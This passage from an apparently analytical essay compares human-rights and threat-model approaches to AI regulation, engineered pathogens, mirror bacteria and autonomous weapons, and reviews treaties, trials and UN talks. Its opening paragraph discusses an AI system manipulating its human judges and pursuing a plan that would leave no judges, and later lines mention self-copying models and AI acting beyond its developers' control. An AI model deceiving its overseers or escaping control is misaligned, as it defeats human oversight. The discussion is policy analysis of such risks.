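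The hardest problem for Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal is that an AI system could obtain a favourable judgment by manipulating the judges instead of avoiding harm to people. They propose giving the judges AI tools and letting them revise old judgments when better tools uncover a deception. The prospect of a later penalty might restrain a system that predicts it will remain under human control, but it would not restrain one whose plan, if it worked, would leave no judges.

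### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Bajgar and Horenovsky imagined an international convention with a specialised agency to assess AI systems. The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 is much more traditional, placing duties on states without specifying how machines should be designed. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, and countries outside Europe can join.

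A state that joins the Council of Europe's AI treaty must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), this duty covers a system from design to decommissioning. The state must uphold principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, assess and reduce risks, and provide remedies when AI violates people's rights. The treaty's wording is broad, and each state has considerable freedom in how it complies.

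The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine promises other appropriate measures without specifying them.

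In its opinion on the draft, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2024) called this "a significant loophole", because private companies develop and use so many AI systems. It added that states already have positive obligations to protect people from abuses by companies. The Assembly was right about the uncertainty, since someone harmed by a private company's AI cannot tell from the treaty alone what her government owes her. But the weaker rule still leaves states some duty to deal with companies, and a strict rule might have driven some governments away from the treaty.

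National security is a larger gap. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although they must still obey international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. The Assembly had proposed deleting the defence exclusion and allowing restrictions only where they were necessary for security or defence, which would have required governments to justify each exception. Under the final treaty, a government needs only to show that an activity belongs to the excluded category.

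These duties do not bind anyone yet. As of October 2026, the treaty has 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states.

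Signing is much easier for a government than ratifying, which may require a vote in parliament and new laws at home. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the delay, discusses the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's description of the treaty as "expressive hard law". The treaty has the form of binding law, but for now it mainly lets governments express support for human rights in AI. Signatories already have one duty under the general law of treaties, which is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

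Suppose the treaty were in force, and a welfare office's AI wrongly stopped a woman's disability payments. Her government would have to make sure she could get enough information to contest the decision and had an authority to complain to. The treaty has no court of its own, so she would depend on national ones. If those failed her and her country belonged to the Council of Europe, she could apply to the European Court of Human Rights, as she can today.

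The treaty would do less to prevent a catastrophe. States must consider how severe and how likely the risks are, and assess whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium. The Assembly had asked for a firmer duty to set up mechanisms for such measures. The treaty mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of the parties will interpret it and monitor compliance, but will have no power to punish a state or halt a dangerous project.

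### The EU AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and it is already law in all 27 member countries. It combines the two approaches by giving different duties to different organisations.

| | Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Duties for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance | Companies that supply the most capable general-purpose AI models |
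| What must they examine? | Who is likely to be affected by a particular use, and how it could harm them | How the model could cause large-scale harm across the EU |
| What else must they do? | Plan human oversight and a way to handle complaints, then notify a national authority | Reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| When do the duties apply? | From 2 December 2027 | Since 2 August 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |

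The welfare office would have to carry out the assessment on the left before it first used the AI. The assessment would cover how often the office planned to use the system, which groups of claimants an error might hurt, and what staff would do if something went wrong. This could have protected the woman by exposing the fault early, but the office would be assessing itself, and it would have to notify the authority of the results without needing its approval. Once the rules apply, she could demand an explanation of the AI's part in the decision. She could also complain to the authority. The Act gives her no right to compensation, so she would have to seek that under other laws.

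The Act treats AI that serves as a safety component in a city's water supply as high-risk but exempts it from the fundamental-rights assessment, even though residents' lives depend on the system. The assessment is required for AI used to evaluate people applying for loans. Other high-risk rules, including those on risk management and human oversight, still apply to the water-supply AI.

The duties on the right depend on what a model can do, and apply before anyone knows whom it might hurt. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, and the European Commission can designate others. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Act's preamble lists dangers that developers should consider, including help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and models that copy themselves,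 the property that most alarmed Joy. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

The Act is far stronger than the convention for preventing a catastrophe. An official who learns that a model gives useful instructions for making smallpox deadlier can act before anyone falls ill. But officials rely heavily on the developer's own tests, and withdrawing a model from sale achieves little if someone has already stolen a copy. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a foreign company that never offered its model on the European market could ignore it.

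The definition of systemic risk covers more than existential risk. It includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that could spread at scale. A model could pose such a risk by discriminating against millions of job applicants or by helping to start a pandemic. Developers therefore have to consider rights too, although these provisions do not give the people affected a personal claim against them.

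The rights assessment was originally due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The welfare office now does not have to assess whom its AI could harm until December 2027. Le Déaut had called for "biodegradable" rules that legislators would review regularly to keep up with technology, but regular review can also lead to delay.

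## Engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria

Human rights lawyers turned to biology twenty years before they turned to AI. In 1997 governments adopted two texts on genetics and medicine, one worldwide and one European. Both protect patients and research subjects but do little for a member of the public who catches a virus that escaped from a laboratory. Scientists who worry about such escapes have mostly relied on threat models. In December 2024 a group of them warned against building mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life.

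### Consent, dignity and the genome

The *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) is the worldwide text, though it is not binding. The member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted it unanimously. Under Article 5, anyone who wants to study or treat a person's genome must first assess the risks and obtain that person's free and informed consent. Article 8 gives people a right to reparation if an intervention affecting their genome harms them. Article 11 rules out practices contrary to human dignity, such as cloning human beings.

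The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention, binds the countries that ratify it. It requires consent and bans genetic discrimination. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and bans changes meant to alter the genomes of a person's descendants.

Article 2 puts the interests and welfare of the human being above the sole interest of society or science. Suppose researchers could finish a pandemic vaccine a month sooner by infecting 100 prisoners without their consent. Ten prisoners would die, and the earlier vaccine would save 10,000 people. The experiment would reduce expected deaths, but the convention forbids it. A government may restrict some of the convention's rights to protect public health, so it could sometimes treat a contagious patient against his will, but it may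 not restrict the rights that protect research subjects.

Both texts suit a case like that of the Chinese twins whose genomes a scientist edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The 2023 legal study *Anticipatory duties under the human right to science and international biomedical law* points out that the children did not carry the virus and that nobody knew whether the procedure was safe. The harm fell on two identifiable people, and their children might inherit it.

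The neighbours of a laboratory that leaks smallpox are not its research subjects or patients, so these rules do not require their consent. Nobody has altered their genomes either, so they could not claim reparation under Article 8 of the UNESCO declaration. Article 15 is more relevant, since under it states should protect public health and try to keep research results from being used for "non-peaceful purposes". But it concerns research on the human genome, and someone making smallpox deadlier would be working on the genome of the virus.

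The Oviedo Convention has a similar limit. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), its drafters rejected the phrase "life sciences" as too broad and confined the text to human medicine and biology. The convention probably would not have covered the Australian mousepox experiment, because the researchers were trying to control mice.

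The drafters did think about humanity as a whole. Their report describes threats to the individual, to society, and finally to "the human species itself". But they were worried about people's growing power to alter the human genome, and a plague can kill everyone without altering it.

### The right to benefit from science

Human rights can also count against restrictions on dangerous research. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, one of the two treaties that gave the Universal Declaration legal force, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires states to respect the freedom that research needs. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) interprets the right to benefit from science as a right to take part in it as well as to receive its results, such as vaccines. A ban on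 research therefore restricts the rights of scientists and of patients whom the research might have cured. Kurzweil made a similar complaint about Joy's plan, but not in terms of rights.

States may restrict the right only if the restriction has a basis in law, promotes the general welfare in a democratic society and is compatible with the nature of the right. If several measures would work, the state must choose the one that interferes least with the right, and its burdens must not outweigh its benefits. The committee requires especially strong reasons for restricting the content of research.

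A government worried about deadlier smallpox could not easily justify banning all virology, because that would also stop vaccine research. It would have a much better case for banning experiments meant to make smallpox deadlier. The test favours narrow bans like Kurzweil's over relinquishing whole fields.

The committee also endorses the precautionary principle, under which people should act to avoid unacceptable harm even without full scientific certainty. Harm can be unacceptable because it threatens life, is effectively irreversible, or is unfair to future generations. These are also concerns in the literature on existential risk. But the committee notes that governments apply the principle more broadly to the uses of science than to research itself, and it does not want precaution to prevent scientific progress.

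This distinction makes sense for a pesticide, which does little harm until farmers spray it, but much less sense for an organism that can copy itself and escape. The dangerous step may be the experiment that first creates the organism, long before there is a product to regulate.

The committee asks states to make international agreements against the most serious technological dangers and to cooperate against pandemics. It is uncertain how far these requests amount to a legal duty. *Anticipatory duties under the human right to science and international biomedical law* concludes that a duty to regulate science before it does harm is still emerging. Such duties concern how a state acts, so one that took reasonable care could have met them even if the virus escaped.

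### Can AI help a beginner?

Joy feared that knowledge alone would let one person start a plague, and Ord later put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next century. Both worries depend partly on how many people have the necessary skills, and an AI system that answers a beginner's questions might increase that number.

Written tests suggest that AI could give beginners good advice on laboratory work with viruses. In 2025 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions matched to their specialities. But a beginner would still have to carry out the advice, dealing with contaminated samples and unfamiliar equipment.

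The research organisation Active Site tested this in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups attempted tasks chosen to represent the skills needed for work with viruses. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

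The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, though chance could explain the difference. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

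The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists over a summer. It is weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group finished that even a doubling of the success rate could have gone unnoticed. It also provides little evidence about newer models, or about trained biologists, who could act on advice that a beginner would struggle to use.

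### Life in mirror image

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right gloves. All known life uses left-handed building blocks for its proteins and right-handed ones for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Chemists have made mirror proteins and mirror DNA, but nobody has made a mirror cell. The mirror molecules could be useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly.

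*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science* by 38 scientists, sets out the danger of mirror bacteria. Some of the scientists had spent years working towards mirror cells. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article.

A mirror bacterium given mirror nutrients should live much as an ordinary bacterium does on ordinary nutrients, since molecules still fit together if all of them are reversed. Problems would begin when it met ordinary life, because living things recognise and attack one another largely by the shapes of their molecules.

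The human immune system detects many bacteria with receptors that fit particular molecules on their surface. It also cuts up their proteins and uses the pieces to alert other immune cells. Mirror molecules would fit many of these receptors badly, and the body's enzymes would cut mirror proteins poorly. An infection might therefore grow without triggering an adequate response. Animals and plants recognize bacteria in similar ways, so a mirror bacterium might infect many species.

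Outside the body, viruses that infect ordinary bacteria and microbes that eat them keep their numbers down. The viruses could not reproduce in a mirror cell, and many of the predators might be unable to digest one. Adamala and colleagues feared that mirror bacteria could therefore spread like an invasive species. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, report the technical study's claim that the bacteria could also drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction.

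### Doubts about the warning

Like grey goo, a mirror bacterium would have to feed itself outside the laboratory. Much of the food in soil or blood has the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients have no handedness, so it might still grow slowly, and that could be enough if little was killing it. There is also more reason to take mirror bacteria seriously than grey goo, because ordinary bacteria show that the basic design works, whereas nobody knew whether Drexler's assembler could work at all.

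The chemist David Perrin, of the University of British Columbia, thought the *Science* article exaggerated the danger but found the technical report more measured. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), he wanted more discussion of how the immune system could respond, what makes bacteria harmful, and the many drugs that might work.

Perrin's point about harmfulness is serious, because mirror bacteria's handedness would also hinder the bacteria themselves. Dangerous bacteria often use specialised proteins to attach to human cells or poison them, and mirror versions of those proteins would fit human cells badly. However, bacteria that rarely hurt healthy people can kill patients whose immune systems have failed, so mirror bacteria that escaped most immune defences might not need such proteins to be dangerous.

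Antibiotics would offer only limited protection against mirror bacteria. Some existing ones might work, and chemists could make mirror images of others, which could allow hospitals to save many patients. But people would need protection for as long as the bacteria remained in the environment, and nobody could treat whole forests or wild animal populations.

No one can settle these questions by experiment without making the organism. Researchers can safely test some steps, such as how immune cells react to individual mirror proteins, but not how a living mirror bacterium would fare in a field. The best outside check so far is a review by Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety, which supported the key findings in 2025, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports. That support gives the warning real credibility, though the committee could only review reasoning about an organism that does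 not exist.

The case for restraint does not depend on a precise probability. Suppose creating mirror bacteria had a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually killing a tenth of humanity. The expected death toll would be 800,000, or 8,000 if the chance were a hundred times smaller. These numbers are invented, and someone could produce similar ones to argue against almost any new technology. The case against mirror bacteria is stronger because the pathway to harm is specific, independent experts have checked it, and society would give up very little by not building them.

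### Stopping before anyone starts

The warning's technical report concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures". Such measures might include making the bacteria dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories. The scientists were open to reconsidering if compelling evidence showed mirror life would be safe. They did not want to stop work on mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce by themselves. Kate Adamala, of the University of Minnesota, halted her research on mirror cells, according to ZME Science.

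Restraint may be easier with mirror bacteria than in Joy's other cases. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives estimates of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars to create a mirror microbe. A lone attacker could not pay for that, so a few large funders could probably prevent the first one from being made by withholding money. Once one existed, the cost would no longer offer protection, because a thief would need only a sample. The European Union, the United States and China have all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019, but according to BBC Science Focus, no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism now.

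The response has been quick but mostly voluntary. At a 2025 conference in Asilomar, California, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Nearly a hundred experts discussed the question that June in workshops at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, where the scientists and ethicists also judged the risks significant. The United Nations University has since published a policy brief calling for a global forum to agree on red lines. The brief quotes the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which considers the risks of mirror molecules low but those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high.

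Britain's public research funder, UKRI, added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed the warning. Guidance and conference statements can influence scientists who want grants and good reputations, but they would do less to stop a government with a secret programme, as the Soviet Union's breach of the biological weapons treaty showed.

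UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Federico Mayor, then head of UNESCO, created the committee in 1992 to draft the genome declaration (Mayor, 2003, *The Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights*). In 2015 it called for a moratorium on editing the human germline, the cells that pass genes to future generations. It also used UNESCO's later declaration on bioethics and human rights as the basis for its work on synthetic biology. A committee with a background in human rights thus reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists who had worked out how mirror bacteria might spread.

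George Church co-wrote the *Science* article with 37 others. Five years earlier, he had presented fears about new technologies as a distraction from the rights of all sentient beings, and had imagined people safely growing almost anything they liked. The article rejects that assumption of safety for at least one organism. He may have changed his mind, and signing a joint article does not commit him to a general theory of risk. But he could sign it without abandoning his views on rights. His example makes it hard to treat human rights and threat models as opposing approaches, though they can still conflict over a particular remedy.

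Church had also argued that bans do not last once a technology's benefits seem to exceed its risks. By that reasoning, a ban on mirror bacteria has a good chance of lasting, because the Carnegie Endowment finds that they appear to lack substantial benefits. The ban should also pass the UN committee's test for restricting science. It would do little harm to patients, because chemists can make mirror-image drugs without a living mirror cell. No milder rule would reliably prevent the bacteria from escaping.

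Research on ordinary viruses is harder to judge. The same experiment may help one laboratory design a vaccine and another make a weapon, and a ban would prevent both. *Anticipation under the human right to science* (2023) stresses that states have to consider the benefits they might lose as well as the harms they might prevent. Banning work on mirror bacteria would sacrifice almost no benefits, but banning a study of how influenza adapts to humans could prevent a better vaccine that would save millions of people.

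## Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon uses its sensors to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. A drone becomes autonomous once software, rather than a pilot watching a video feed, decides when it fires. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots" and have sought a treaty against them for more than a decade. Some object on human rights grounds and others warn that the weapons could let a few people kill on an enormous scale, but both groups mostly want the same treaty.

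It is unclear how widely armies already use these weapons. In April 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) cited a UN report that loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, had "hunted down" fighters in Libya, but added that humans still made the final decisions on specific attacks. By November 2026, activists believed that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not common, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. News reports often blur the difference between these drones and piloted ones. For example, Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'* reports that drones killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan between January and May 2026, a figure that covers drones in general.

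### From the law of war to human rights

*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The report relied mainly on the law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law. Under this law, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, even sleeping ones. But they must distinguish combatants from civilians, and they may not launch an attack if they expect it to harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain.

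*Losing Humanity* argued that machines could not make these judgments. In one of its examples, a mother runs after her children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it.

Human rights law is stricter about killing than the law of armed conflict, and it applies in peacetime as well as war. For example, it allows a police officer to use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. During a war both apply, but the law of armed conflict largely determines whether a killing in battle violates the right to life.

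The two organisations based their case on human rights in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (Human Rights Watch, 2025). *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) lists the rights and principles at stake as life, peaceful assembly, privacy, remedy, dignity and non-discrimination.

Suppose the police send an armed autonomous drone over a march and set it to fire on anyone who approaches their line and doesn't stop when ordered to. A deaf woman keeps walking. An officer might have noticed that she looked confused and waved her back, but the drone kills her. The killing violates her right to life, because she threatened nobody and the police had gentler ways to stop her.

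If the developers trained the software only on people who could hear, it may also have discriminated against her. They may have needed footage of thousands of strangers to train it, which raises privacy concerns. Other people may stay away from the next march. Her family has a right to a remedy, but the commander can blame the software and the manufacturer can blame the commander. Her dignity is also at issue, because the drone killed her without any understanding of what a human life is worth.

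The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, argues that every use of force by an autonomous weapon in policing would be unlawful. According to Blick's *Volker Türk*, his reason is that machines cannot keep judging, as a situation changes, whether force is necessary and whether something less harmful would work. The UN Human Rights Committee also raised the problem of machine judgment in its comment on the right to life. This argument depends on what machines can do, so it could weaken as AI improves, but Türk's other point, that nobody can hold an object to account, would still apply.

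### Killing without soldiers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries about the number of people such weapons could kill. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, he described a drone about the size of a tin of shoe polish, carrying a few grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them. Because they need no human operators, a small group could launch them all at once.

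Human operators matter because they limit how many people a small group can kill. If every drone needs its own pilot, an attack with 10,000 drones takes 10,000 pilots. Some might refuse to take part, and others might warn the victims. With autonomous drones, ten people might be enough to carry out the same attack, and the software costs almost nothing to copy.

Russell also stresses that the attackers could choose their victims. A nuclear bomb destroys a whole city, but drones could look for men of military age or members of one ethnic group. *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell made with the Future of Life Institute in 2017, shows swarms of tiny drones killing politicians and student activists. Joy had feared that nanotechnology could produce similarly selective weapons.

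If a million drones were launched and one in ten killed someone, 100,000 people would die, roughly as many as in Hiroshima. But at a guessed price of $100 per drone, the attack would cost $100 million. The attackers would also have to get the container close to a city and find victims who had fled indoors. A state or a rich armed group could perhaps do this, but the lone biologist Joy feared could not. The war in Ukraine has made the scenario more credible than it was in 2017. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that drones caused most of the year's casualties there.

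CNA reports that Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups have framed the issue as "existential". The drones themselves are unlikely to pose an existential risk in Bostrom's sense. Unlike the robots that Joy feared would replace humanity, they do not copy themselves, so the killing would stop when the supply of drones ran out. An attack that killed 100,000 people would also fall far short of one proposed threshold for a global catastrophe, which is ten million deaths.

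Autonomous weapons could also contribute to an existential catastrophe by helping a dictatorship last indefinitely. *Losing Humanity* warned that dictators could use them against their own people without worrying that the troops would change sides. Governments have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. If a ruler no longer needed soldiers, an uprising would be much less likely to succeed. Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, and a human rights lawyer would object to the dictatorship however long it lasted.

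### Which weapons would each argument ban?

Anews' *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late* (2026) reports that Türk wants to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, as well as those whose workings and effects people cannot fully understand, predict, explain or control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, proposes a similar ban and restrictions on all other autonomous weapons.

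A treaty based only on the danger of mass killing could be narrower. It might set a minimum size for autonomous weapons or limit how many a country could own. The table applies both arguments to five weapons.

| Weapon | Human rights argument | Mass-destruction argument |
|---|---|---|
| A million small drones that hunt people | Ban | Ban |
| Twenty expensive, very accurate drones that hunt people | Ban | Little objection, unless cheap copies follow |
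| A police robot that fires stun darts | Ban | No objection |
| Thousands of cheap drones that attack power stations | Restrict, or ban if unpredictable | Ban, or limit the number |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Restrict | No objection |

The twenty accurate drones are the hardest case for the human rights argument. Suppose tests show that they mistake a civilian for a soldier in one attack in 1,000, while human soldiers do so in one in 100. In a war, the right to life would then seem to favour the drones. A state might also solve the problem of remedy by promising to compensate every victim, whoever was at fault.

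The case against these drones would then depend mainly on dignity, the objection that a machine does not understand the value of the lives it takes. An artillery shell does not understand this either. Supporters of a ban reply that a person chose to fire the shell at a particular target. But an officer also chooses to launch the drones, and the law already lets her bomb a building without knowing who is inside. Dignity seems a weak reason for a ban if soldiers would mistakenly kill ten times as many people as the drones. It is a stronger reason if the drones are only as accurate as soldiers.

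Russell's argument gives a more practical reason to ban the twenty drones. The expensive part may be the software that recognises people, and anyone who steals it could install it on cheap drones. A ban on all autonomous weapons that target people would stop armies from developing that software. But the ban would be hard to enforce, because an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether a pilot or a program decides when it fires. A limit on size or numbers would be easier to check.

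Drones that destroy a country's electricity supply in winter could kill many thousands of people without targeting anyone directly. The law of armed conflict protects civilian infrastructure, but a ban that covered only autonomous weapons aimed at people would leave these drones legal.

### Could autonomous weapons save civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not panic or want revenge for a dead friend. It can also wait to be sure before firing, because losing it costs only money. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Arkin favoured a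 moratorium until robots could outperform soldiers, because a permanent ban might lead to more civilian deaths.

The survey is good evidence that soldiers behave badly, but not that robots would behave better. *Losing Humanity* answered that emotions also restrain people, since a soldier who feels pity may hold fire when the rules would let him shoot. Neither side can tell from these arguments how many civilians would die, because that depends on how accurate the weapons are in battle, where the enemy is trying to fool them.

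Armies could also get some of the benefits of autonomy without giving up human control. Software could block a strike when it detects children near the target, and a person would still have to approve every strike. But an enemy can jam a drone's radio link, which prevents anyone from approving its strikes. An autonomous drone can carry on without the link, so jamming gives armies a strong reason to want autonomy.

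A person's approval may also mean very little. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises an article in the *Guardian*, mentions reports that the American military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If twenty officers shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision, and a treaty that required only a person's approval would allow this.

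More accurate weapons can still cause more deaths if they make attacks easier to carry out. Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks with human pilots and one in 20 kills a civilian, so 50 civilians die. Autonomous drones cut the rate to one in 100, but the army no longer needs pilots, so it makes 10,000 attacks and kills 100 civilians. These numbers are invented, and an army might instead use its better weapons sparingly. Arkin and Russell could both be right, because Arkin's argument is about how well each robot behaves and Russell's is about how many robots there are.

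The law of armed conflict forbids a commander from attacking civilians with a drone, just as it forbids attacking them with a rifle. It is less clear what she must know about a drone's software before launching it, or how long she may let it search for targets. Some governments say no new treaty is needed because existing law already covers every weapon, but a treaty could settle both questions.

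### Treaty talks in Geneva and New York

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. One of these banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote and includes every UN member. At least two dozen countries outside the CCW attended the Assembly's talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) prefers the Assembly partly because it can consider human rights, whereas the CCW has concentrated on the law of armed conflict. This would matter to the deaf woman's family, because the CCW applies only to armed conflict, so a protocol to it would not cover a police drone.

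In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked countries to agree on rules for autonomous weapons by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026 and said the world was "dangerously close" to a future in which such weapons could target humans, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World must rein in autonomous weapons*. That October, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolution called for negotiations but could not force any country to join them.

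The CCW held its Seventh Review Conference in Geneva the following month. In a message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as UN News' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026) reports. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on one. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

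Russia did the most to obstruct the talks. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The delegates never adopted an agenda and had to negotiate informally all week. Diplomats quoted in the *Guardian* accused Russia of filibustering but said the American delegates were looking for a compromise.

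The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Rauf says that Russia insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions", and that the text omits the word "negotiate". A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" because a binding agreement remained possible.

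The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) reports that the ICRC said such rules were more urgent because AI systems had proved able to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. The agreement does commit governments, after more than ten years of discussion, to drawing up an instrument within two years. But Russia can still block the result in 2028 and has given no sign that it will change its position.

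Supporters could instead write a treaty without Russia's consent. Groups of willing countries did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the *Guardian* that countries can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined the landmine treaty or the cluster munitions treaty.

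A treaty without the major military powers would help the human rights campaign more than Russell's. If 100 countries promised never to let a machine decide to kill someone, people in those countries could invoke that rule against their own governments and police. The treaty might also make such weapons less acceptable elsewhere. It would do much less to prevent a mass attack, because a single country outside it could make millions of the drones and sell them to anyone.

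## Whether warnings of extinction by AI distract from present harms

Campaigners against autonomous weapons mostly want the same treaty, whether they worry about the right to life or about mass killing. The two groups have disagreed much more in the wider debate about AI. Since 2023, many people who work on discrimination, surveillance and labour conditions have argued that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from people AI already harms.

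### Two warnings and a reply

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had made *Slaughterbots* with Stuart Russell, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop, though more than 2,000 people soon signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, according to DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru.

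The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper is known as "Stochastic Parrots" because it compared the models to parrots that repeat likely sequences of words without understanding them. Gebru and the other listed authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, criticised the letter within days. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and turned the discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

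DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. In human rights terms, the four authors were naming duty-bearers. They thought the Future of Life Institute's letter dwelt instead on what future machines might do. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the institute, whose major donors included the Musk Foundation. She added that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

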